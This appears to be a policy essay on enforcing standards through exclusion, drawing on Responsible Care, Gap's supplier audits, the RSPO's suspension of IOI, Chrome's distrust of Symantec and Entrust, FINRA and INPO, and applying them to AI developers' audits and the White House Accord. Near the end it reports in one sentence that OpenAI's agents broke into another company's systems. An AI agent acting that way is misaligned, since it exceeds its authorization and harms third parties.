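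Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, without the government authority that bank examiners have. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

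NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models alarmed some people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. So outside assessors can publish findings that a company might not welcome. But as with OpenAI, METR's conclusions do not lead to any set sanction.

Both companies choose their own assessors, a practice the Gujarat experiment removed. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the assessors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations have the expertise and some already work with several developers. Rotating assessors would bring a new perspective, but each new team would need time to learn a developer's systems, which may change before it finishes.

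### Who counts as an auditor

Some American states have begun to write auditing into law. In Illinois, SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on access, keeping records and publishing results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and contributed to the Illinois bill's wording. Developers cannot avoid a required annual audit by ending a pilot, but they still have to find an auditor.

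California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. A companion law, SB 813, asks a state agency to convene interested parties to develop standards for auditors. If California can remove an auditor from the registry for a dishonest report, it can threaten auditors with exclusion too. The coalition points out that auditors already have a reputation to protect, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them.

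Six companies promised outside assessments under the White House Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work.

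Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit if accreditation became a requirement. Her objection is still sound, and she accepts that neither technical researchers nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. But accreditation alone would not be enough, since RINA was an accredited certification body when it approved the factory in Karachi.

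## Evidence that exclusion changes what firms do

The Gujarat experiment improved the auditing but did not change the regulator's powers. A test of exclusion would keep the inspections the same and add or remove the threat to shut firms out. A study of suppliers to the clothing retailer Gap comes close to this. Most other studies compare members of a scheme with outsiders, or one scheme with another, which makes it harder to tell the threat's effect from other differences.

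### Responsible Care, a scheme that expelled nobody

The American chemical industry was very unpopular in the 1980s, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier, and most did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

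The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. As King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

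King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

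Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members. Membership may have protected these companies somewhat, since after an accident they could say they had followed accepted practice.

Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after the programme began, but that increase came from non-members. Members improved no faster than they had before 1990.

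The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. That test has little statistical power because it relies on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

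A larger problem for our purposes is that no version of Responsible Care with sanctions existed for comparison. The study shows that a scheme without sanctions can fail, but not that sanctions would have made this one succeed. Its codes let companies choose their own targets, so they might have achieved little even if the association had expelled members for breaking them.

### Responsible Care after it became stricter

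The association gradually put more pressure on its members. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that in 1996 the association required all members to put every practice in place by the end of 1999. Previously, only a consultant had known how each company was doing. Now the association gave the names of the slowest companies to a committee of its board, and board members and staff contacted them. In 2000 it decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and send the ranking to all of them.

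Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, although the association maintained that it had expelled nobody. A count of expulsions can therefore understate how many firms a scheme pushes out, because a company that expects expulsion has good reason to resign quietly first. A trade association that depends on membership fees may also prefer a quiet resignation.

Optional outside checks began in 1994. The association hired a consulting firm to lead teams of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The teams checked whether a company had the required systems, such as a written plan for responding to a chemical spill on the road, but not whether those systems worked.

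A defender of the programme quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that by October 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Basta later praised the programme's "mandatory compliance and auditing features" in the trade magazine Chemical Processing and thought it had moved ahead of other industries' programmes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme improve.

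These accounts describe stricter procedures but don't show that emissions fell. The effect of outside certification would also be hard to isolate, because the deadline, the ranking and the resignations came within a few years of it. If the dirtiest members resigned, the average member would look cleaner after certification even if no company had changed anything.

### Which firms join a scheme that expels members

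Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, examined this selection of firms directly. They compared members with non-members in four American trade-association programmes:

- Responsible Care, for chemical manufacturers
- the Responsible Distribution Process, for chemical distributors
- the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, for forest and paper companies
- Encouraging Environmental Excellence, for textile manufacturers

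Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than others in their industry. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which had expelled members for failing to comply, attracted firms that polluted less. This fits the idea that heavy polluters join a scheme for protection if nobody checks or punishes them, but stay away if they expect to be expelled.

It is hard to know whether expulsion made the difference, because there were only four programmes, they covered different industries, and the pressures on firms to join varied. According to Nash, forestry and chemical companies had to adopt their programmes to belong to their trade associations. The textile programme was optional, and about a third of the association's members took part. Those that did tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct.

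Even if expulsion did explain the difference, it may have given the scheme cleaner members without making any firm cleaner. Suppose that a scheme has 100 members with average emissions of 50, and that it expels ten whose emissions average 140. The average among the remaining 90 falls to 40, although every firm pollutes as much as before. The expulsions would still help customers and insurers tell which firms are safe. They would reduce pollution only if the excluded firms lost business to cleaner ones or cleaned up to get back in, or if the other members cut their emissions to avoid expulsion.

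### Gap before and after it threatened its suppliers

*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) provides the best evidence on whether a threat changes a firm's conduct. The paper covers repeated audits at 1,366 factories in 33 countries, using audit results and purchasing records from 2010 to 2019 that Gap provided.

Auditors visited each factory about once a year and looked for more than 700 kinds of violation, from missing protective equipment to unpaid overtime. A formula turned the violations into a score, and a factory that scored below a fixed threshold failed. Until 2016, failure led to closer monitoring and more help with the corrective action plan, but rarely to a loss of business. From mid-2016, the Gap managers who placed the orders also told failing factories that they could lose the contract. A factory usually had at least one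 more chance to pass an audit. In 2017 and 2018, Gap dropped more than 40% of the factories that had failed twice in a row, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations*.

#### The comparison

Amengual and Distelhorst used a regression discontinuity design, which here means comparing factories just below the passing threshold with factories just above it. Comparing all the factories that failed with all those that passed would be misleading, because the two groups differ in many ways. If two factories are similar, one might fail by a point because a worker left a box in front of an exit that morning, while the other passes by a point. If the first factory then does better than the second at the next audit, the failing grade and what followed from it are the likely cause.

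Comparing factories just above and just below the passing threshold works only if factories cannot aim for a score just above it. That would have been difficult at Gap, where even the auditors did not know the score until they returned to the office and entered the violations into a computer. The researchers also found no suspicious cluster of factories that had only just passed.

| Period and source of audits | Effect of failing on the next score, in points | 95% confidence interval | Audits compared |
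| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–2014, no threat | −1.2 | −4.0 to 1.6 | 1,164 |
| 2015 to mid-2016, no threat | −2.2 | −19.6 to 15.1 | 172 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019, with threat | 11.6 | 2.8 to 20.4 | 275 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019, with threat, independent audits only | 29.3 | 5.5 to 53.1 | 38 |

*Figures from Amengual and Distelhorst. Gap changed its scoring scale in 2015.*

When a factory faced the threat of exclusion, failing an audit raised its next score by about 12 points and its chance of passing by 22 percentage points. Failing had no detectable effect on the next score without that threat.

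The independent audits came from Better Work, a programme run by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation. They help address the worry that factories respond to a threat of exclusion only by hiding violations, because Better Work's visits are unannounced and its auditors generally don't know how Gap grades its suppliers. But only 38 of these audits were close enough to the threshold to use, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

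#### Other explanations

Gap introduced the threat everywhere at about the same time, so something else that changed in 2016 could have caused the improvement. Amengual and Distelhorst interviewed Gap's managers, who said the threat was the only major change to the consequences of a failing grade. The result also held when the researchers left out Bangladesh, where new safety programmes had followed the Rana Plaza collapse.

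The evidence is less certain than the headline result suggests. The estimated effects in the two periods that used the same scoring scale differ by about 14 points, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 19 points. The case that the threat mattered therefore depends mostly on the comparison with 2010–2014, when Gap used a different scale. The estimate for those years is precise enough to rule out an improvement anywhere near as large, so a real change seems likely.

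The scores could also have risen because Gap dropped the factories it expected to fail again, leaving only the better ones in the data. However, factories just below the threshold were no more likely to disappear from the data before their next audit than those just above it. This is reassuring, although the estimated difference could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

#### How much the factories improved, and which ones

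After Gap introduced the threat of exclusion, the average failing factory went from 21.6 violations to 16.3 at its next audit. The most serious violations, such as blocked emergency exits and verbal abuse, fell from 0.8 per factory to 0.2. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because factories are more likely to fail an audit when conditions are temporarily worse than usual. Even before the threat, 64% of failing factories passed their next audit, compared with 85% afterwards.

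A factory could therefore pass and still have many faults. Amengual and Distelhorst expect most suppliers to stop improving once they no longer risk losing the contract. If so, a buyer that wants further progress has to keep raising the pass mark.

The threat worked mainly on factories that had supplied Gap for at least six years. Failing raised their next score by about 26 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 points among newer suppliers. Long-standing suppliers probably had more to lose, which fits the earlier model of a firm's choice. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (2025), the published version of the study, adds that failing suppliers improved most when they faced strong competition in their product category. A buyer can replace such suppliers more easily, so they have more reason to believe the threat.

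Other buyers may get weaker results, because a factory has much less to lose from exclusion by a small buyer that might leave next season anyway. Gap often bought more than a third of a factory's output, and half of its suppliers had worked with it for over six years. Amengual and Distelhorst cite research that found the average relationship between a clothing factory and a buyer in Bangladesh lasted two years.

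### More orders as a reward

A buyer can also promise more business to factories that comply. *Does Compliance Pay?* (Distelhorst and Locke, 2018) examined whether buyers do this by comparing changes in compliance with changes in orders at more than 2,000 manufacturers in developing countries. Factories that reached compliance received about 4% more orders a year on average (95% confidence interval: 1% to 7%). The increase came from clothing factories, whose buyers had faced years of campaigns against sweatshops.

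A reward of this size is unlikely to pay for much. Suppose a factory sells $1 million of shirts a year to a buyer and keeps 5% as profit. Orders that were 4% larger would add $2,000 a year in profit, enough for a few fire extinguishers but not a sprinkler system. Losing the buyer would cost the factory $50,000 a year until it found a replacement.

The 4% rise in orders may not be purely a reward for compliance either. A factory that hires a better manager might correct its overtime records and start delivering on time in the same year, and the buyer may order more only because of the deliveries. Distelhorst and Locke's data show that compliance and orders rose together, which is weaker evidence than the comparison around Gap's threshold.

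Porteous, Rammohan and Lee (2015), in *Carrots or Sticks?*, surveyed a few hundred companies about how they treated their suppliers. Companies that offered incentives, such as more business or training, tended to report fewer violations. This seems to favour rewards over penalties, and Amengual and Distelhorst cite the survey as part of the case for cooperation that they set out to test.

However, the companies reported on the success of their own programmes and chose which methods to use. Companies with worse suppliers have more reason to use penalties rather than rewards, so penalties would be associated with more violations even if they worked. Only a small minority of the companies surveyed used penalties such as ending the relationship, which left few cases from which to judge whether penalties work.

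### The suspension of IOI

In 2016 the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), the main certification scheme for palm oil, suspended one of its founding members, the Malaysian company IOI Group. The year before, the research organisation Aidenvironment had filed a complaint accusing three IOI subsidiaries in Ketapang, in Indonesian Borneo, of clearing forest and peatland in breach of the RSPO's rules.

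The suspension took effect on 1 April and barred the whole IOI group, not only the three subsidiaries, from selling its palm oil as certified. Large customers, including Unilever, Mars and Kellogg, announced they would stop buying from IOI, and its share price fell. Shares in palm oil companies also move with the price of palm oil, so the fall is not a reliable measure of what the suspension cost.

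IOI said that the RSPO had treated it unfairly, and in May it challenged the decision in court in Switzerland, where the RSPO is registered. It dropped the case in June and concentrated on an action plan for the Ketapang plantations. The RSPO accepted the plan and lifted the suspension in August, on condition that IOI kept reporting on its progress and let independent experts check the work.

IOI saw the August decision as recognition that it had done what the scheme required. Greenpeace thought the RSPO had let the company back in based on promises, before IOI had repaired the damage. In September, Greenpeace activists blockaded IOI's refinery in Rotterdam. The campaign continued until April 2017, when IOI made further commitments covering its own plantations and its suppliers.

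IOI, a large company, went from suspension to reinstatement in about four months. APRIL, the paper company that the FSC excluded in 2013, still had no approved remedy plan three years after signing its agreement. IOI stood to regain certificates and customers immediately, whereas APRIL had already gone without the FSC's label for a decade. But a scheme can also speed up reinstatement by requiring less, and the RSPO let IOI return with most of the repair work still to do.

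It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from the RSPO. The customers had no binding joint agreement like the one in Bangladesh, and many had their own policies against deforestation, so campaigners might have persuaded some of them to leave even without a suspension. But the suspension gave all of them the same public reason to act on the same date. IOI made more commitments in 2017, after it had regained its certificates, which suggests that customers and campaigners had leverage of their own.

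### Threat, help or reward

Gap continued to offer technical help after it began to threaten its suppliers, so its results compare help alone with help plus a threat. They suggest that help alone did little for factories near the threshold, but they cannot show whether a threat would have worked without help. A factory manager who has never planned a shift without illegal overtime may need both a reason to change and someone to explain how. In Boudreau's experiment in Bangladesh, better-managed factories accounted for most of the improvement, which also suggests that a factory's ability to change matters.

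Threat and reward are also not fully separate. Klein and Leffler argued that the threat of lost business works only if the business is worth keeping, so a generous long-term contract can strengthen the threat.

These results are limited partly by what the researchers could measure. King and Lenox relied on emissions data that companies reported themselves. Gap's scores rest on social audits, which are poor at detecting some abuses, such as preventing workers from forming a union. Short and colleagues found that the number of violations an audit records also depends on who conducts it. Tying the threat of exclusion to a score gives a factory a reason to fix the problems the score includes, and perhaps to neglect others.

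Each factory in the Gap study also knew that Gap could drop it and order shirts elsewhere. IOI was a much larger target, but its customers could still buy palm oil from other growers. Neither case shows what happens when buyers cannot easily do without the firm they are threatening.

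## Who has the power to shut out a large firm

In 2017 the web depended on Symantec, an American security company, far more than Gap depended on any one shirt factory. Symantec ran several of the best-known certificate authorities, which are companies that vouch for the identity of websites. If a browser had suddenly rejected their certificates, it would have shown warnings on many legitimate websites. Google still shut them out of Chrome, but the process took more than a year.

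Stockbrokers and nuclear power companies are hard to exclude because customers depend on them to hold savings and supply electricity. The body that polices American brokers has a legal mandate. The nuclear operators' own safety body has no such mandate, but it works alongside a government regulator that can close a plant.

### What a certificate authority does

When you type your bank's address into a browser, someone else on the same wifi network could try to impersonate the bank. To prevent this, the bank gets a certificate from a certificate authority. The authority checks that the applicant controls the web address, then signs a certificate linking the address to the bank's encryption key. The browser accepts the certificate only if the signature traces back to one on its list of trusted authorities.

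Browser makers such as Google and Mozilla decide which certificate authorities their browsers trust. If Google removes an authority from its list, Chrome users see a full-page warning when they visit a website that uses one of its certificates. Few businesses would tolerate that, so most buy their certificates elsewhere. A removed authority therefore has poor alternatives to being on the list, at least for public websites.

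The browser also enforces the exclusion automatically, so a website owner who wants to keep using a delisted authority can't make visitors' browsers accept its certificates. In Bangladesh, by contrast, some clothing brands kept receiving goods from factories they had agreed to drop.

Certificate authorities have to meet a private standard, the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of authorities and browser makers. An authority that breaks the rules publishes an incident report and says what it will change, much like a factory with a corrective action plan. Google's own policy adds a broader requirement that an authority's value to Chrome users exceed the risk of continuing to trust it, which gives Google a lot of discretion. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it sometimes judges competitors.

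### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

On 19 January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to a series of questionable Symantec certificates. An investigation then found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about their security deficiencies. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), this continued a pattern of problems that included an incident in 2015.

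Google's first proposal, as the SANS Internet Storm Center described it, would have lowered the maximum age of certificates Chrome accepted with each new version, to 33 months in June 2017, 27 in August and 21 in September. After input from Symantec, Mozilla and others, Google settled at the end of July on a slower plan with fewer deadlines.

| Approximate date | What changed in Chrome |
| --- | --- |
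| 24 October 2017 | Chrome's tools for web developers began to flag certificates that would soon stop working |
| 1 December 2017 | Cut-off for new certificates: Chrome would not trust any that Symantec's old systems issued after this date |
| 17 April 2018 | Chrome stopped trusting certificates issued before June 2016 |
| 23 October 2018 | Chrome began to reject all remaining certificates from the old systems |

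Google announced the timetable widely on 11 September 2017. Websites with the oldest certificates had until April 2018, about seven months, to replace them, and the others had more than 13 months. Google acknowledged that April 2018 was much later than the dates it and Mozilla had originally proposed, in August and late 2017. During the extra months, users had to rely on certificates from a system Google no longer trusted. However, the plan removed the oldest certificates first, and *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes those as the most at risk.

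Website owners could get a replacement certificate from any authority that Chrome still trusted, but some waited a long time. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), published two weeks before the April deadline, warned that sites with old certificates would break. Before the final deadline, Google tested the change on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, and many of the remaining sites then replaced their certificates. In the main October release, Google applied the change to a small percentage of users and raised that to 100% over several weeks, so that owners who had missed every warning could find out before it affected all their visitors.

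Symantec could have rebuilt its systems and returned, but it sold the business to DigiCert, another certificate authority, which took over issuing certificates on new infrastructure. Customers could stay with the brand, and the people responsible for the failures no longer ran it. Google also exempted from the exclusion a few authorities that operated under Symantec's name in the certificate system but had independent management and audits.

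Google acted with other browser makers, and the Chromium project describes the removal as the result of a consensus among them. Their agreement probably mattered, because if only Chrome had rejected the certificates, some users would have blamed Chrome and opened the same site in another browser.

### Entrust, 2024

Google excluded Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, for a different kind of failure. On 27 June 2024, *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) reported that Entrust had had persistent problems since 2020 and was in difficulty with Mozilla and other browser makers. A few hours later, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates.

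Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and no measurable progress after public incident reports as reasons to stop trusting Entrust certificates. Google did not claim that anyone had used an Entrust certificate to attack a website. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, assured customers that the events had "no security implications" and that their certificates were secure, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*.

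He may have been right about the existing certificates, and Google let them keep working. But an authority that repeatedly fails to follow rules or fix its mistakes is more likely to make a dangerous mistake eventually. Google could act on that risk without waiting for an attack, because under its policy it weighs an authority's usefulness against the risk the authority poses.

Google originally planned to block Entrust certificates issued after 31 October, then moved the date to 11 November to fit its release schedule. Website owners therefore had about four and a half months' notice. They could also buy a new Entrust certificate just before the cut-off and use it until it expired, though Google pointed out that this only postponed the switch. Companies that used Entrust on their internal networks could set their own computers to keep trusting it.

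Chrome's engineers also had a better tool than in 2017. The browser could check the timestamps that public logs add to a certificate, so it could reject new certificates and accept old ones without relying on Entrust's word about when it had issued them. An excluded authority therefore could not keep selling certificates by backdating them.

Six years is a long grace period, and Google described no interim sanction during that time. Entrust therefore had a reason to put off expensive changes, and it may have misjudged when exclusion would come. Under the Bangladesh protocol, a factory at least receives formal notice when it moves closer to exclusion.

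### How phasing lowers the cost of exclusion

Both removals gave customers time to switch but took new business away from the authority. An example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 10,000 websites use an authority that a browser maker wants to exclude. Replacing a certificate early costs a website $200 in staff time, while switching authorities at renewal adds only $50. If visitors see a warning, the website loses $2,000 in business before its owner fixes the problem. Suppose also that 2% of owners miss the deadline, however long it is.

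| Method | Websites that show a warning | Total cost to websites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject all the authority's certificates today | 10,000 | $22 million |
| Give notice, then reject all of them (as with Symantec) | 200 | $2.4 million |
| Give notice, then reject only new ones (as with Entrust) | 200 | $0.9 million |

*Illustrative figures.*

If the browser maker expects backing down to encourage other authorities to cause $5 million of harm, it will carry out either phased removal but not an immediate one. Phasing therefore makes the threat credible as well as less disruptive. Websites no longer need much protection, so the authority has little reason to hope that the browser maker will back down for their sake.

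A phased exclusion still penalizes the authority heavily. From the cut-off date it has almost nothing to sell to public websites, and sensible customers start leaving when they hear the announcement. During a grace period, by contrast, the firm keeps its business and may still avoid exclusion by complying.

Phasing in an exclusion leaves the firm's existing products in use. Google accepted this for Entrust, whose certificates it let run until they expired, but would not accept it indefinitely for Symantec because it had lost confidence in the certificates themselves. Phasing by purchase date protects almost nobody if the main danger comes from products already in use.

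Exclusion also works only if customers have an alternative. Chrome's list included many other authorities, whose certificates do the same job. Where customers have no alternative, a delay helps only if someone can build one before the deadline. In the Symantec case, DigiCert expected to have its new infrastructure fully working by 1 December 2017, about four months after the browser makers and others agreed on the plan.

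### FINRA and the power of law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Such bodies are called self-regulatory organisations. The law requires most broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account) to join FINRA if they deal with the public. FINRA's head of complex investigations told Congress that its members include most of the broker-dealers doing business in the United States (Smith, 2026).

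FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA in turn.

A FINRA case might begin when an examination finds a broker making needless trades to earn commissions. FINRA's staff ask for records, and the firm can settle or contest the charges at a hearing. The penalty may be a fine, a suspension or, at worst, expulsion. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that a firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Entrust had no comparable agency to appeal to. Appeals slow exclusion, but they also make it harder for a firm to dismiss the result as arbitrary.

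The Cato Institute describes FINRA membership as practically indispensable. Unlike a forestry company, which can join another certification scheme if it dislikes one, an expelled broker cannot avoid the consequences by founding a more lenient association.

#### Expelling a large broker

FINRA has the same legal power to expel any member, but expelling a large one would be far more disruptive. Its members have an average of about 200 registered people each, and many are much smaller. Expelling a broker with five employees might inconvenience a few hundred customers, while expelling one of the largest could force millions of people to move their savings and might unsettle the markets. Expulsions of small brokers are therefore weak evidence that FINRA could expel one of its largest members.

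The browser makers' method might help here too. A regulator could immediately bar a large broker from opening new accounts and give existing customers a year to move. This would still be disruptive, because moving a pension is harder than replacing a certificate, but much less so than closing the firm overnight.

#### Less frequent examinations

FINRA has recently relaxed some of its oversight. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA is moving certain firms from an examination every four years to one every six, and now gives advance notice as standard. It has also expanded a programme that resolves problems informally. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, says FINRA cares about the "right outcome", not the number of cases or the size of fines.

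If a breach can begin at any time and only an examination would reveal it, the average wait for discovery rises from two years to three. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, this reduces the weight of any later penalty by about 10%. The reduction may be smaller in practice, since complaints and trading data also reveal breaches. The Wealth Advisor's *Elizabeth Warren Questioning Finra Enforcement Practices* reports that Senator Warren had earlier questioned a fall in enforcement actions and FINRA's reluctance to publicise penalties. Fewer cases could mean better conduct or weaker enforcement, but unpublicised penalties do little to deter other firms.

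#### The argument over self-regulation

Several proposals for governing frontier AI copy FINRA, reviving an old argument about whether an industry should police itself. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. He warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

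Established firms might be glad to expel a small rival but reluctant to expel a large member that pays much of the standards body's budget.

Thomas defends the model, arguing that good design can prevent this. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas expects some members to favour enforcement, because a rule may cost them much less than it costs a competitor. He also wants the government supervisor to be able to punish firms directly, so that the private body has a reason to act first. He concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same funding and expertise, but doubts that it would.

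A public majority makes a board independent only if the public members are themselves independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* mentions concerns that the interests of FINRA's public governors can shift over time, and that the board's priorities can shift with them.

Other critics think FINRA has too much power. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which has argued against FINRA in court, raises constitutional objections to copying it. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends a version for AI but mentions an earlier Examiner article that called such bodies opaque and unaccountable. Steele would address the problem of private power with more public oversight, whereas these critics would rather not delegate the power at all. Neither side disputes that FINRA can exclude a firm, which is the power that would be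 hardest for a voluntary scheme to reproduce.

### Peach Bottom and the nuclear operators

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO evaluates and grades its members' plants, but only the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close one. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Every operator therefore has a reason to care how the others behave.

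Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how much that shared interest could achieve. A senior executive at the company sent the NRC a copy of a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history (Austin, 1988).

#### Two years of warnings

In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's top two executives. A year later they gave the plant INPO's lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", met him privately, and sent a team to check on progress. In October 1986, INPO raised the plant's grade by one step.

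The NRC was pressing the company too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 after a series of operator errors, and that November its chairman met the chief executive privately. The company responded with improvement plans and a reorganisation.

None of this was enough. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The engineers complained to management about the operators' conduct, and when that failed they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO's evaluators had correctly identified poor supervision, but the decisive evidence came from the engineers, who worked there every day.

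#### Pressure on the board

Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and presented a recovery plan. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant reopen, but that the improvements were unlikely to last unless headquarters changed. In September, INPO returned the plant to its lowest category. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, publicly rebuked the executives that month and ruled out an early restart.

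INPO then asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation. The company refused at first, but handed them over after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The interviews in those records included allegations that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

In his January 1988 letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have faced consequences. He provided copies for every director and asked the company to show the letter to the plant's co-owners, the NRC and the insurer.

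Austin replied to the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues but that senior management accepted full responsibility. The company was looking for someone from outside to lead its nuclear operations and had already hired 29 other outsiders. Some of these changes must have begun before Pate's letter, and the NRC was demanding reform at the same time, so we can't tell how much INPO achieved on its own.

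The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a record $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That is roughly $10 million a month. The $200,000 penalty of 1986 was less than the cost of one day of shutdown, which helps explain why the company took the shutdown more seriously.

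#### The insurer and the other operators

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insured the plant, had asked Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send it every evaluation report. An insurer that sees a bad grade can raise the premium or refuse to renew, so a private evaluation by a peer group can cost a firm money. Pate's letter does not mention the insurer doing either to Philadelphia Electric, so the case shows how evaluations can lead to pressure from an insurer but not how strong that pressure is.

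The co-owners also had money at stake, and each belonged to INPO. These groups mostly applied pressure in private. Confidential grades may encourage staff to speak frankly to evaluators, but investors and local residents can't react to grades they never see.

INPO also kept working with Peach Bottom throughout the shutdown, whereas the council's staff in Bangladesh stop dealing with a factory once they exclude it. Because the NRC had imposed the shutdown, INPO could keep its access to the plant and push for changes beyond those needed to reopen.

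### What a voluntary club lacks

A voluntary club with only a few members has little to gain by expelling the largest, as the earlier model of the scheme's choice suggested. Expulsion would also do that member little harm, because it could keep selling the same products to the same customers.

A Lawfare article on AI regulation lists three things a voluntary body lacks: statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. FINRA has all three. Google had none of them but could still shut out Symantec, because it controlled something Symantec's customers needed. A club without a legal mandate, including one made up of AI developers, could therefore still have power if such a gatekeeper supported it.

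The party that excludes a firm also needs to be independent of it. Google did not depend on Symantec's membership fees, and the NRC did not depend on Philadelphia Electric's goodwill. A club that gets a fifth or more of its income from one member is in a much weaker position to exclude that member. It could reduce this problem by collecting several years' fees in advance, or by giving the decision to people the members do not pay.

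The firm's customers also need alternatives. Websites had other certificate authorities, and Philadelphia Electric could buy replacement power. Even a gatekeeper with a clear legal right to exclude a firm will hesitate if the firm's customers have no substitute.

INPO's arrangement with the insurer is probably the easiest part to copy, since it needs only a contract. Members of an AI standards body could agree in advance that inspectors will send every report to their insurers, their main customers and the relevant regulator. The body still couldn't shut anyone out, but a member that ignored its warnings would know that organizations with that power had read them.

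## What AI developers have committed to, and what happens if they fail

On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page promise to put controls and audits on their most powerful AI models. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Developers' own safety frameworks have much the same gap. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, no private scheme had the power to punish OpenAI for it.

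### What the companies' own frameworks promise

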